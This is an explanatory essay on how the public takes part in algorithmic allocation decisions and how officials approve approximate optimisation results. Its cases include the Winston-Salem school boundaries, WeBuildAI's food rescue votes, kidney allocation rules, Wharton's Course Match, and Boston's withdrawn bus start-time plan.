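Respondents ranked academic performance highest, and special programmes also ranked high in many schools. The team used neither, reasoning that the district can change a school's grade and programmes, and that both also depend on who attends, which new boundaries alter. Including them in the objective would have treated today's differences between schools as permanent. Safety came up often in written comments, but the team had not offered it as an option and did not add it, partly because earlier research had found that parents sometimes use safety as a coded way of talking about race, and partly because it had no standard data on safety.

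The team's vetoes are defensible, and it explained them in print. After the Seattle committee, few people would say that an official must write every popular preference into an allocation rule. But the people who cared most about school quality had their views counted only on three other matters. They would have found the team's reasons more convincing if it had gone back to the public with a question, such as whether the district should pair new boundaries with new programmes at low-rated schools.

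The team then measured whether the survey had made any difference, which few public bodies do. It ran the software 30 times with equal weights and 30 times with the survey weights, for up to ten hours a run. The table gives the averages. The segregation index runs from 0, when students from poorer areas are spread evenly across schools, to 1, when they are completely separate.

| | Existing boundaries | Equal weights | Survey weights |
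|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary: average drive, miles | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Elementary: segregation index | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Routes from elementary to middle school | 59 | 63 | 65 |
| Middle: average drive, miles | 3.35 | 3.07 | 3.08 |
| Middle: segregation index | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Routes from middle to high school | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| High: average drive, miles | 4.03 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
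| High: segregation index | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The last two columns are almost the same. The team also found no significant link between what respondents at a school wanted and what that school got. It attributes this mainly to geography. People at schools with many poorer students tended to want integration most, but many of those schools are close together in the city centre, and a limit on driving distance leaves few ways to mix their students with others. Guan and colleagues say the result does not show that community input is useless, since weights might matter in other places or under looser constraints. They may be right, but in this district the responses of more than 8,400 people, put through a careful formula, had almost no effect on the outcome.

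A few people who dealt directly with the team had more influence. One member of the district's staff saw an early draft and wondered whether the software could still improve travel and integration without increasing the number of split feeder patterns. The team added that as a constraint. After talks with the district, it also added a constraint against making any school more segregated than it already was, unless the school's mix stayed within 15 percentage points of the district's. When staff noticed that the first measure of poverty missed some rural, mostly white areas, the team widened it, which raised the share of students classed as lower-status from about 40% to about 50%. A steering committee of school board members and community leaders did not want the new map built from the old planning areas, so the team split those areas up. Constraints and data determine which maps are possible,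 and the weights only affect the choice among those maps, many of which may be nearly equal in score.

The committee released three drafts in February 2025. According to WS/FCS, Map A did the most for socioeconomic diversity, Map B gave up a little diversity for much shorter routes and more stable feeder patterns, and Map C gave up more diversity. By the first revision, residents had sent more than 2,700 comments through the project's website. WS/FCS reported that the team then moved parts of the village of Clemmons back to their old middle and high schools because the drives had grown too long, returned several neighbourhoods to Whitaker Elementary, and fixed a split in the Abington area of Kernersville.

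Here residents could explain what was wrong with the line on a particular street and get it moved. This process also has a turnout problem. A formula can correct a ranking for race, but it can't easily correct complaints about individual roads in the same way, so neighbourhoods that write more letters may win more changes. The district also held community sessions across the county, but these help only if people attend.

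Besides rankings, the consultation collected recorded sessions and written survey answers. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws on those answers and about 170 hours of recordings. The researchers used language models, with people checking the output, to turn 2,480 personal accounts into 124 first-person stories, each blending several residents' experiences, and put them online for the community. In an experiment, stories built on experiences earned more respect and trust than stories built on opinions, but did not shift people's views on diversity in schools. The stories could express things a ranking can't and helped residents hear one another, but they didn't give residents a way to set the objective. The paper discloses that seven of its nine authors either worked for the district or had been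 hired by it as consultants.

### The maps since September 2025

Late in 2025, a school board committee reviewed a revised plan. According to WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up*, the plan would move 11.7% of student addresses into new zones, cut feeder splits by 31%, save an average of 1.19 miles per bus route and improve socioeconomic diversity by 5.1%. The plan had become more cautious since the test run with survey weights, which moved about 17% of students. The district said it had now heard from more than 18,200 people.

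Meanwhile the district had fallen into a financial crisis, and the argument for the maps shifted towards saving money. WHQR's *WS/FCS residential boundary changes to improve transportation* (2026) reported that officials expected to save more than 1,700 miles a day and over $1 million a year. Most of the students whose zone would change already attended their new school by choice, and they would regain the bus service that the district had cut.

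On 12 May 2026 the board approved the plan by six votes to three. Diaz (2026) reported in *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* that some members doubted whether a district recovering from a financial crisis could carry out such a change. Frank Pantano, one of the project's leaders and a co-author of both papers, replied that the old boundaries required extra routes and drivers, so keeping them would be harder. The district now plans to review its boundaries at least every five years. This may give the public more influence than the survey did, because people who dislike the new boundaries will not have to wait another generation to contest them.

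WS/FCS's *Board of Education Wrap-Up* reported that affected families would be notified by 1 October 2026 and would have until 1 November to choose to stay at their current school. Those who stay must provide their own transport, so a family without a car has little real choice. Democrats won all nine board seats in that November's election, and WHQR's *Democrats secure all 9 WS/FCS school board seats* (2026) reported that only two sitting members had kept theirs. A largely new board will be in office when the maps take effect in the 2027–28 school year.

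### Models that vote on where food goes

Survey weights reflect only each respondent's first choice. A project in Pittsburgh, now a standard reference, tried to capture much more of each person's judgement. Volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue drive surplus food from shops and caterers to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, often choosing whichever was convenient, and 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to lighten the work and spread the food more fairly. This raised a question of values, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas and sending food to poorer ones means longer drives for volunteers.

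Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff settle that trade-off. They worked in stages over a year:

1. From earlier interviews the researchers drew up eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood an organisation serves, and how long it had gone without a donation.
2. Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food, 40 to 50 times.
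3. A program learned from those choices how much each factor counted for that person. It gave every recipient a score, the sum of its factors multiplied by the person's weights, and allowed for some randomness in the answers.
4. Participants who wished to could also write their own scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor.
5. Each participant saw both models, along with the cases in which they disagreed, and picked the one that better reflected their views.
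6. For every donation, all the models ranked all the possible recipients, and a vote combined the rankings.

The vote used the *Borda rule*. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0, and the option with the most points wins. The number of votes each group has can change the winner. In the invented example below, one pantry is near the donor, one serves a poor area and one is large.

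| Group | Ranking | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | poor area, large, near | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | poor area, near, large | 24 |
| Volunteers | near, large, poor area | 19 |
| Donors | near, large, poor area | 11 |

If each group had one vote, the near pantry would win with 5 points, ahead of the pantry in the poor area with 4 and the large one with 3. With the votes in the table, the pantry in the poor area wins with 140 points, ahead of the near one with 84 and the large one with 76.

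Those are the actual vote numbers, averaged from the participants' proposals. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. According to *WeBuildAI*, 13 of 15 put the charity's staff highest, because staff knew the whole operation, and 14, including the donors themselves, put donors lowest or joint lowest. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100. It is reasonable to trust experience, but this gave the staff, whose own decisions had been lopsided, nearly half of the power over the new rule.

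The models predicted participants' choices fairly well. The researchers tested them on 50 new comparisons for each of 14 participants. On average, the learned models matched a participant's answers 83% of the time and the handwritten rules 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier progress report, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had put the figure at about 90%. Some fits were poor. One volunteer's learned model agreed with her only 56% of the time, while her handwritten rule agreed 80% of the time. Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the learned model. One recipient organisation's representative refused his, although it predicted his answers better than his own rule, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from individual cases.

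The method of asking affected the answers. Participants said that comparing pairs felt emotional because it called real organisations to mind, while one called writing a rule "robotic". One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and she decided that size should not matter only when she wrote a rule. A method like this helps people form a view as well as record one, so whoever designs the questions has some influence over that view.

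When tested on past donations, the combined algorithm served needier recipients better than the staff had, without making drives longer. The participants trusted it and thought it fair, and building it exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. This is good evidence that non-specialists can specify an objective in detail. It is weaker evidence about legitimacy, because the test used historical records and the people who called the system fair had volunteered, spent hours on it and seen their own model at work. Of the 23 who began, 15 completed every individual session. All but one were white, and everyone who described their education had at least attended college.

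The people who eat the food had no model of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know how the food reaches a pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke for them. The researchers planned to look for ways to include clients later. They also left two facts about recipients off the list, the type of organisation and its address, because these might have prompted answers based on assumptions about race, age or gender. As in Winston-Salem, designers used a veto to keep prejudice out. After the models' votes were counted, a staff member still chose from the software's top twelve recommendations, which came with an explanation of how each group had ranked them.

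### Ten years of argument about kidneys

Far more people need a kidney than there are kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, a national transplant network created under a 1984 law writes the rules for allocating them. *Voices in the Code* (2022), by David Robinson, follows the network's attempt between 2004 and 2014 to replace a rule based mainly on waiting time. Under that rule, a kidney likely to last for decades could go to a patient with few years to live, while a young patient could receive one that soon failed and have to rejoin the queue.

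In 2007 the network's kidney committee presented a new idea at a public forum in Dallas. The committee would estimate how many more years each patient would live with a particular kidney than without it, and give weight to that gain, which it called life years from transplant. The same rule gave Ben the clinic place. A 30-year-old who could expect 35 years with a transplant and 15 without would gain 20 years, while a 65-year-old who could expect 12 years with one and 6 without would gain 6.

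Patients and doctors objected that the score would move kidneys from older people to younger ones, and that the predictions were too uncertain to be given so much weight. The formula was also hard to explain. In 2011 the committee published a simpler scheme. The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival, and most of the others to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials warned that the age bands would probably violate age discrimination law, and the committee dropped them.

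The kidney allocation rule that took effect in December 2014 still matched the longest-lasting kidneys with the patients likely to live longest. Age remains one of four factors used to estimate how long a patient will live, along with diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant. Waiting time stayed central for other kidneys, but it was now counted from when a patient began dialysis instead of when a hospital put them on the list. This helped patients referred late, who were disproportionately Black. Patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys received extra priority, and their share of transplants rose sharply afterwards.

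Unlike the survey in Winston-Salem, this process let people challenge the objective itself, and the objective changed. The committee helped by publishing simulations of who would gain and lose under each version, so people could argue about consequences as well as principles. The process took ten years, during which the old rule stayed in force. Hearings and written comments also favour professionals and organised patients over people who have never heard of the network or whom no doctor has referred for a transplant.

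Robinson also warns that a fight over a formula can draw attention away from injustices the formula does not address, such as who reaches the waiting list. One such injustice lay in the data, because laboratories had long used an equation for kidney function that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. This delayed their place in the queue. The network did not bar the race adjustment until 2022, and it then required hospitals to restore the waiting time that patients had lost because of it.

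The network's next reform is *continuous distribution*, which replaces ranked categories of patients with a single score that adds up several weighted factors. This makes the weights easier to see, but also gives people more of them to dispute. The network moved lungs to this system in March 2023. For kidneys, it asked the public to compare pairs of goals online, much as the Pittsburgh participants compared pantries. In early 2025, after several years of work, it had still not adopted a kidney version.

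### Taking part without deciding

Arnstein's ladder of participation has eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and "therapy", aim to win people over and give them no influence. She regarded the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Only the top three, from partnership upwards, involve sharing power. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use the ladder in *Position* to argue for a public "right to AI". They warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people in without giving them any real say, and call for mechanisms that turn discussion into influence.

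In Winston-Salem, the survey weights entered the software but hardly changed the maps, so a mechanism for including residents' views may not be enough. The team learned this only because it ran the software both with and without the weights. Any public body could easily run this test and publish the results before claiming that residents shaped a plan. In Pittsburgh, the votes determined the ranking, but the researchers had selected the factors. In the kidney case, the strongest objection succeeded partly because it had a basis in law.

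Research can also use the language of participation without giving participants any power. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests WeBuildAI's vote as one way to govern AI systems assembled from parts that many people contribute. It reports that the researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally and had not put any collective governance into practice.

Even a binding vote can miss what people want. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a study of school assignment, argues that methods built on individual preferences can hold back social justice, because people need more expressive ways to take part than choosing among given options. For example, no boundary that respected the driving limit could provide much integration for the parents in central Winston-Salem who put it first. Guan and colleagues suggest that different school-choice rules or new magnet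 schools, which draw students from across a district with special programmes, might do more, but the software could change neither.

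## What does it mean to approve an approximate solution?

The Winston-Salem team gave its software up to ten hours for each run. When a run reaches such a limit, planners take the best plan the software has found, so a board that adopts it approves a plan that may fall short of the optimum. The board needs to know how far short it could be. It also needs to know which other plans came close, because different families may do better under those.

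### Too many plans to check

In a hypothetical district, four schools have 310 (A), 300 (B), 200 (C) and 190 (D) bus riders. Two schools must start early and two late, so that each bus can serve one school in each group. The district needs enough seats for the larger group. The number of riders in that group is the peak, and the district wants it to be as small as possible. There are six possible timetables.

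| Early | Late | Peak | Peak if C really has 180 riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | B and C | **500** | 500 |
| B and C | A and D | **500** | 500 |
| A and C | B and D | 510 | **490** |
| B and D | A and C | 510 | **490** |
| A and B | C and D | 610 | 610 |
| C and D | A and B | 610 | 610 |

Boston has 125 schools, and for decades it used three start times. That allows about 4 × 10⁵⁹ timetables, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 10⁴³ years to check them all.

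Good software can rule out many plans at once. After it finds a timetable with a peak of 500, it can discard every timetable that puts A and B together, because those two schools alone have 610 riders. Some problems are still too hard for it. Splitting schools into two groups with the smallest peak is one of a family of problems that computer scientists call *NP-hard*. A method that solved every case of one of them quickly would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, reported a consensus among computer scientists that no such method exists. That consensus was unproven and concerned the hardest cases, and real cases can be much easier.

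Adding aims to a plan tends to make exact answers harder to compute. Das observes that they are typically hard to compute efficiently when a plan must serve both a social goal and a notion of fairness. The size of the problem is also one of the objections to computing a plan for a whole economy.

### What an approver can conclude

A *heuristic* is a search procedure that usually finds good plans but does not prove how good they are. In *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who were on the MIT team, describe the heuristic they built for Boston. The software starts from some timetable and picks a few schools at random. It finds the best start times for those schools while holding the others fixed, then repeats with another random selection until nothing improves.

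Such a search can get stuck. Suppose the four-school district lets any number of schools start early, and the search has reached the timetable with A and C early, which has a peak of 510. Moving any single school to the other start time raises the peak to at least 690, so a search that changes one school at a time stops there. Swapping C and D would lower the peak to 500, but that changes two schools at once. The usual remedy is to run the search many times from random starting points. Someone approving a heuristic plan can conclude that no small change would improve it. Bertsimas and his co-authors also found that their method came close to the optimum on invented districts, which is good evidence about Boston only if Boston resembles those districts.

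A *time limit* is weaker evidence of a plan's quality because it shows only when the search stopped. A plan that took 48 hours to find may be excellent or poor.

A *guaranteed ratio* is a proven limit on how far a method's result can be from the best possible one, and it is known before anyone runs the method. One simple method takes the schools from largest to smallest and puts each in whichever group has fewer riders so far. With two groups of any size, its peak never exceeds the smallest possible peak by more than a sixth. It can reach that limit. If five schools have 300, 300, 200, 200 and 200 riders, the method produces a peak of 700, but putting the two largest schools in one group and the three smallest in the other gives a peak of 600. With schools A to D, the method finds the best answer, 500. An approver who knows only the ratio can be sure that the peak is at most a sixth above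 the smallest possible, but is likely to think the plan is worse than it is.

The *optimality gap* is a proven limit on how far this particular plan can be from the optimum. To find it, the software usually solves an easier version of the problem, which gives a number that no plan can beat. Here, the easier version could let a school split its riders between the two groups. The 1,000 riders would then divide evenly, so no timetable can have a peak below 500. A committee would therefore know, without seeing any other timetable, that the 510 timetable is at most ten seats, or 2%, worse than the best. The 500 timetable has a gap of zero, so the search can stop, but a zero gap doesn't show that the framing or the rider counts are right.

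### Nearly equal plans and different early risers

The timetable with A and D early is 2% better than the one with A and C early. For the families at C and D, this difference determines who has to get up first. But if C really has 180 riders, the timetable with A and C early is better, by 490 to 500. Overcounting riders by more than ten at A or C, or undercounting them by more than ten at B or D, is enough to reverse the ranking, and a few children moving house or getting a lift from a neighbour could cause such an error.

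The district could also swap the two groups, so that B and C start early and A and D late. The swap would change every family's morning at no cost. Further computing cannot settle the choice between the two timetables, because their scores are identical.

The district could break the tie by adding another aim, such as sparing the schools with the most pupils from poor families. The scores would then differ only because someone had decided how much this aim counts. The choice among near-equal plans therefore belongs to people, whether they make it directly or by reframing the problem. The score matters more when the difference is large. Putting A and B together would take 110 more seats, perhaps two extra buses, and a committee would need a good reason to pay for them.

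Near-ties turn up in realistic problems too. Bertsimas and his co-authors compared start times for an invented district whose schools all started at one of three times. Spreading bus trips evenly across the three times took 151 buses, and choosing the times by computer took 136. Letting the middle group start at any five-minute interval between 8:00 and 9:00 reduced the number to 134, but no school still started at 8:30, so saving those two buses would have changed many families' mornings. In Boston itself, they explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and found that the city could have fewer high school students starting very early and fewer young children finishing very late at little or no cost. A plan much kinder to students could therefore cost almost the same as the cheapest one. San Francisco's school district later preferred a good enough timetable to the best-scoring one.

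### Course Match

Each semester, about 1,700 students at the Wharton business school choose from up to 350 courses. A system called Course Match has assigned the places since 2013. Students score courses from 0 to 100 and receive a budget of tokens (about 5,000 for second-year students). The software then looks for course prices at which demand matches the number of seats when every student gets the best timetable they can afford.

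Prices that exactly match demand to seats may not exist. If two students with equal budgets both want the last seat in a course, both will request it at any price within their budgets, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Course Match therefore gives each student a small random bonus, at most 80 tokens for a second-year student. This settles most ties, but some mismatch between demand and seats can remain, so the solution is approximate. Economic theory guarantees that some set of prices keeps the mismatch small. In spring 2014, the guarantee allowed a mismatch equivalent to all 351 courses being two seats over or under capacity.

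The search for prices is a heuristic with a 48-hour limit. That spring it tried two million sets of prices, out of about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible. It did far better than the theory guaranteed, but some courses were overfull, which the school could not allow. A second stage raised prices until no course exceeded its maximum. This changed the timetables of 327 students, nearly a fifth of the total. A third stage let students spend up to 10% more tokens on seats that were still empty. Second-year students went first, and within each year students went in order of their random bonus, smallest first.

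Seven computers each ran the whole process and produced a different allocation. The allocations left between 13 and 33 seats empty in courses that had a price, and those seats were worth 0.02% to 0.33% of the value of all seats. Wharton's administrators chose the allocation with the least waste, then had to rerun the search because some courses changed at the last minute.

That measure of waste does not depend on which students got which seats. Using it to choose is defensible here because the bonuses are random, the stakes are one semester's courses, and students can drop and add courses afterwards. Administrators who compared the seven allocations name by name could also have favoured someone. A school board choosing a timetable is in a different position because its plan places a lasting burden on whole schools and neighbourhoods.

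Students learn little about the approximation. Wharton's *Course Match User Manual* (2020) promises each of them "the best schedule that you can afford" and says that breaking a tie is "akin to flipping a coin". The word "approximate" appears only in the titles of two papers it cites. The promise is true at the final prices, but another run of the same search would have produced different prices. Budish and colleagues write that the designers valued the promise because it won students' acceptance, and that they rejected one way of fixing overfull courses partly because it would have made the promise false. Students can follow the citations to a full public account, which partly meets Lazar's publicity requirement, but a sentence in the manual about the seven allocations would have met it more fully.

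Students answered the same survey questions about Wharton's previous auction in 2013 and about Course Match in 2014. The share who gave one of the top two scores rose from 28% to 65% for fairness and from 45% to 64% for satisfaction with their own timetable. Popular courses were also spread more evenly. The share of second-year students who got none of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32% in autumn 2012 to 13% a year later. The surveys measure perceived legitimacy relative to an auction that students had come to dislike, and different classes answered in the two years. The evaluators had designed Course Match and disclosed that one of them, and a laboratory overseen by another, could earn royalties from it.

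The system also depends on students scoring courses accurately. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) describes the laboratory experiment that helped persuade Wharton to adopt it. Students envied one another's timetables less than under the auction. However, their mistakes in reporting preferences meaningfully harmed the results, and even a perfect search would have optimised for those inaccurate scores.

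The approximation has since almost disappeared. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, describe a new heuristic that matched demand to seats exactly in every real case they tried, in under an hour on a laptop. A variant now in use removes the need for the third stage, in which students early in the queue might pick up an excellent course. The heuristic's speed also let the researchers test whether students could gain by misreporting their preferences. At one of three schools, they found a simple trick they had missed in more than a year of work, and they added a constraint that made such tricks much harder to find.

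Wharton used Course Match for its autumn 2026 courses, and Columbia Business School's *Course Match Overview* describes the version that Columbia students use. Even with exact matching, the outcome is not inevitable, because small differences in tokens still determine who gets the last seat.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Agencies that adopt a predictive model face a similar choice, often without noticing. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model would refuse and an equally accurate one would grant. It cites findings that this disagreement is greatest near the cutoff between yes and no and disproportionately affects minority groups.

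In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often similarly accurate medical imaging models give different results. They trained 1,500 models in groups of 50, and the models in each group differed only in the random numbers from which part of the training started. In the main experiments, with two exceptions, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any model and the best in its group. Yet the share of images on which a group disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood cell models to 50% for one group of breast ultrasound models. These figures count an image as disputed even when only one of the 50 models differs from the rest, so they overstate how often replacing one model with another would change a patient's result, but they do show that some patients' results depended on a random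 number.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a finer measure, pairwise disagreement, as the average disagreement between pairs of models about one case. If seven of ten models would approve an applicant and three would refuse, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. An agency could send such applicants to an official and let the software decide the cases on which the models agree. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend this kind of division but warn that models can also agree on a wrong answer.

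Multiplicity also gives officials room to choose. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that models with similar accuracy may differ in fairness. By comparing several, an agency can therefore pick one that treats groups more equally with little loss of accuracy, whereas training only one leaves that choice to chance.

In the school example, the early and late groups are both workable plans, and neither is mistaken. But when two models disagree about whether someone will repay a loan, at most one of them can be right, and nobody can know which when the decision is made.

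### Drawing lots

If two people's claims are almost equal, an official could decide between them by lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. A person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it. Suppose one kidney is available and two patients have claims based on their chances of survival, 0.51 and 0.49. If the hospital always picks the higher number, the second patient has no chance because of a difference of 0.02. Broome argues that if fairness demands equal chances for equal claims, it can hardly demand no chance for a claim that falls just short. He proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better odds. The loser at least had a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself.

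Jain and colleagues add two arguments of their own. Predictions are uncertain, and ranking people strictly by them ignores that uncertainty. And if many employers or agencies rank people in the same way, the same people are refused everywhere, whereas separate lotteries spread the refusals across more people.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could be grossly unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues adapt his point to two patients who need the same kidney. If their survival chances were 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient would sometimes get it. Jain and colleagues accept the objection and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off.

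A lottery also loses some benefit, since places go to people who rank lower. Jain and colleagues measured this loss using Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With places for a quarter of the people, they gave half the places to those at highest predicted risk and drew lots for the other half among people near the cut-off. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed that long fell by only 0.8%. They also tried a lottery based on multiplicity. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and drew lots among the rest, with odds set by how many models had selected each person. For one type of model, this lottery allocated 32% of the places and lowered that share from 64.3% to 64.1%.

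Lotteries do not suit every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court must establish what each defendant did, not compare defendants' claims to a scarce good. Lotteries may also be unpopular. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey of 357 online workers, who disliked both choosing at random between models and using a single model as if the others did not exist, and preferred a human decision-maker. Their preference does not show that lotteries are unfair, but an agency that uses one should expect to have to explain it.

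A lottery suits the four-school district well, because tossing a coin between the two timetables with a peak of 500 gives every family an even chance of the later start and costs nothing. But a coin toss doesn't take past timetables into account. If D has started early for ten years, its families have a reason to get the later start this time, and a fair-minded committee would have the schools take turns instead. Boston's 1990 policy required schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, but the district never enforced it.

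### What to put in front of the approver

A committee that receives one plan and one score can do little except say yes or no. To change a plan sensibly, its members need four things:

- **The optimality gap, beside the likely error in the data.** If the gap is 2% and the rider counts are usually 5% out, more computing is pointless and better counts would help more. If no gap is available, staff should say so and report how much the results of repeated searches varied.
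- **Several plans that differ in ways people would notice.** The ten best-scoring timetables may be the same one with a single small school moved. Staff can ask the software for the best plan that keeps D off the early start, or for one that changes at least 20 schools.
- **Who loses under each plan, compared with today.** For bell times, this means the schools whose hours get worse, how many children attend them, how many of those families are poor, and whether the same schools lost last time.
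- **What happens when the data change.** An error of 5% at A alone could be 15 riders, enough to reverse the order of the two best pairings. Staff can rerun the search with plausible errors and mark the plans that stay near the top.

Staff can produce all this by running the same software again with extra constraints or altered numbers. The committee can then choose the 510 timetable over the 500 one and explain publicly why, for instance because the families at D have had the early start for long enough. If every plan on the list is unacceptable, the committee should send back the aims and constraints for revision, because a longer search would only find slightly better versions of the same plans.

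## Why did Boston withdraw its computed school timetable when San Francisco kept one?

In December 2017, Boston's school committee approved later start times for high schools before parents had seen any school's new hours, and the district withdrew those hours the same month. In 2021, San Francisco's school district chose new hours for all its schools using software from a team that included Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had also worked on Boston's timetable. The new hours took effect that August.

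### How Boston's software tied buses to bells

The Boston project began as a public competition to plan bus routes. Delarue and Martin, then doctoral students at MIT, won it with their adviser, Dimitris Bertsimas. The journal article *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's software, which assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and then assigns buses to the routes. A bus that has dropped off one school's pupils can start a run for another school. The best plan therefore reuses buses most effectively, and may not give each school the fewest buses, Route Fifty (2019) reported.

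When schools share buses, changing one school's start time can affect the others. Suppose that 40 buses take teenagers to high schools for 7:20 and then take younger children to elementary schools for 8:30. If the district moves the high schools to 8:30, it must either pay for up to 40 more buses or move the elementary schools to the early run. A vote for later high schools can therefore also change elementary school hours, even if the question doesn't mention them.

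In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, the MIT professor Joi Ito explains that, before the competition, the difficulty of calculating the cost of a new timetable discouraged officials from considering one. The MIT software took about half an hour to do work that had taken staff several weeks. The team then built a second program to search for start times, aiming for lower costs, later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children so that they got home before dark, and a fairer spread of the popular hours. The team also tried to give priority to special education.

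### What the plan promised and what families got

Under Boston's plan, the share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8:00 or later would have risen from 27% to 94%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The share of elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%, according to the MIT team's article. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that under the old hours, a start between 8 and 9 was the most common only among white students, and only 39% of them had it. Under the plan, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have had it.

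Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, puts the savings from the whole plan at $20 million a year, which seems to include about $5 million from the new bus routes. The designers put the savings from the timetable alone at $12 million, and Goodman puts them at up to $15 million.

The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through these and other outreach. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, accepted that most parents at the meetings had supported later start times for high schools. But in a statement on the Boston Teachers Union website, it said that nobody had asked them about earlier start times for elementary schools, and that no parent at the meetings knew more schools would end up starting at 7:30 or before. Respondents to the district's survey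 overwhelmingly preferred to start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*.

Boston's new timetable would have changed school hours by a median of one hour. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would have ended at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10. One father there, an attorney whose wife also worked, told WBUR that after-school care could cost families thousands of dollars more.

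The Henderson School in Dorchester teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, from kindergarten through high school. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, yet moved the Henderson's opening from 8:30 to 7:15. One family there already needed almost two hours to get a three-year-old with a feeding tube out of the house. Another parent asked whether anyone had thought to take the school out of the calculation. The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the scheduling software for one school.

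A petition had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday morning and later passed 8,000. About 80 people testified against the timetable, and protesters, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms", drowned out the superintendent, Tommy Chang, when he tried to reassure them. By 15 December Chang was promising to rethink the plan and finish it by mid-January. A week later, with another demonstration due at City Hall, he cancelled the changes for the following year. The Dorchester Reporter noted that City Councillor Andrea Campbell welcomed the decision as extra time to shape later changes. But the district soon abandoned the timetable.

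Boston kept its computed bus routes, which it had begun using in the summer of 2017, before the argument over school hours. The routes let the district run about 50 fewer buses, 7% of the fleet, which it estimated saved $3 million to $5 million a year. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* cautions that this figure is hard to pin down, because costs also rise as students join the system. It adds that a new superintendent was worried in 2019 about how many buses still ran late. By then, staff were running the software each summer to make a master schedule and altering it by hand during the year. The routes probably survived partly because staff can correct a bad stop, and a new stop rarely forces a parent to change jobs or pay for childcare.

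### Why the timetable failed

The best-supported explanation is that the district asked people about its aims and then surprised them with the results. Many of the angry parents told WBUR that they supported later start times for high schools and objected only to the changes at their own school. They had agreed to a goal without knowing how it would affect them. John Descoteaux, the transport director of nearby Lowell, called the affair a problem of communication. Clearer explanations would certainly have helped, but they would not have shortened the 11-hour day that the Mendell father's five-year-old faced.

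The size of the worst losses also depended on how the MIT team set up the problem. Any new timetable would have left some families worse off, and the team knew from surveys that some people at every school would dislike a change. Yet, as Ito notes, the team could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as days ending at 1:30. A rule that no school may move by more than an hour would have excluded the Mendell's new hours, though it would also have reduced the savings. Goodman thinks a plan that gave more weight to stability might have won more support, but she adds that more stability in Boston would have meant less equity. The plan the protesters preferred might therefore have kept more of the old advantage for white students.

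Ito first sided with the protesters. On the day of the withdrawal, the Boston Globe published an article he had signed that blamed the city's political process. A few weeks later, the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, though white families made up only about 15% of the school system. He came to believe that people would have considered the new hours better overall if they had understood the goals, although he doubted that privileged families would willingly give up good hours. Families who gained from the change had less reason to march, so the protest was a poor sample of opinion.

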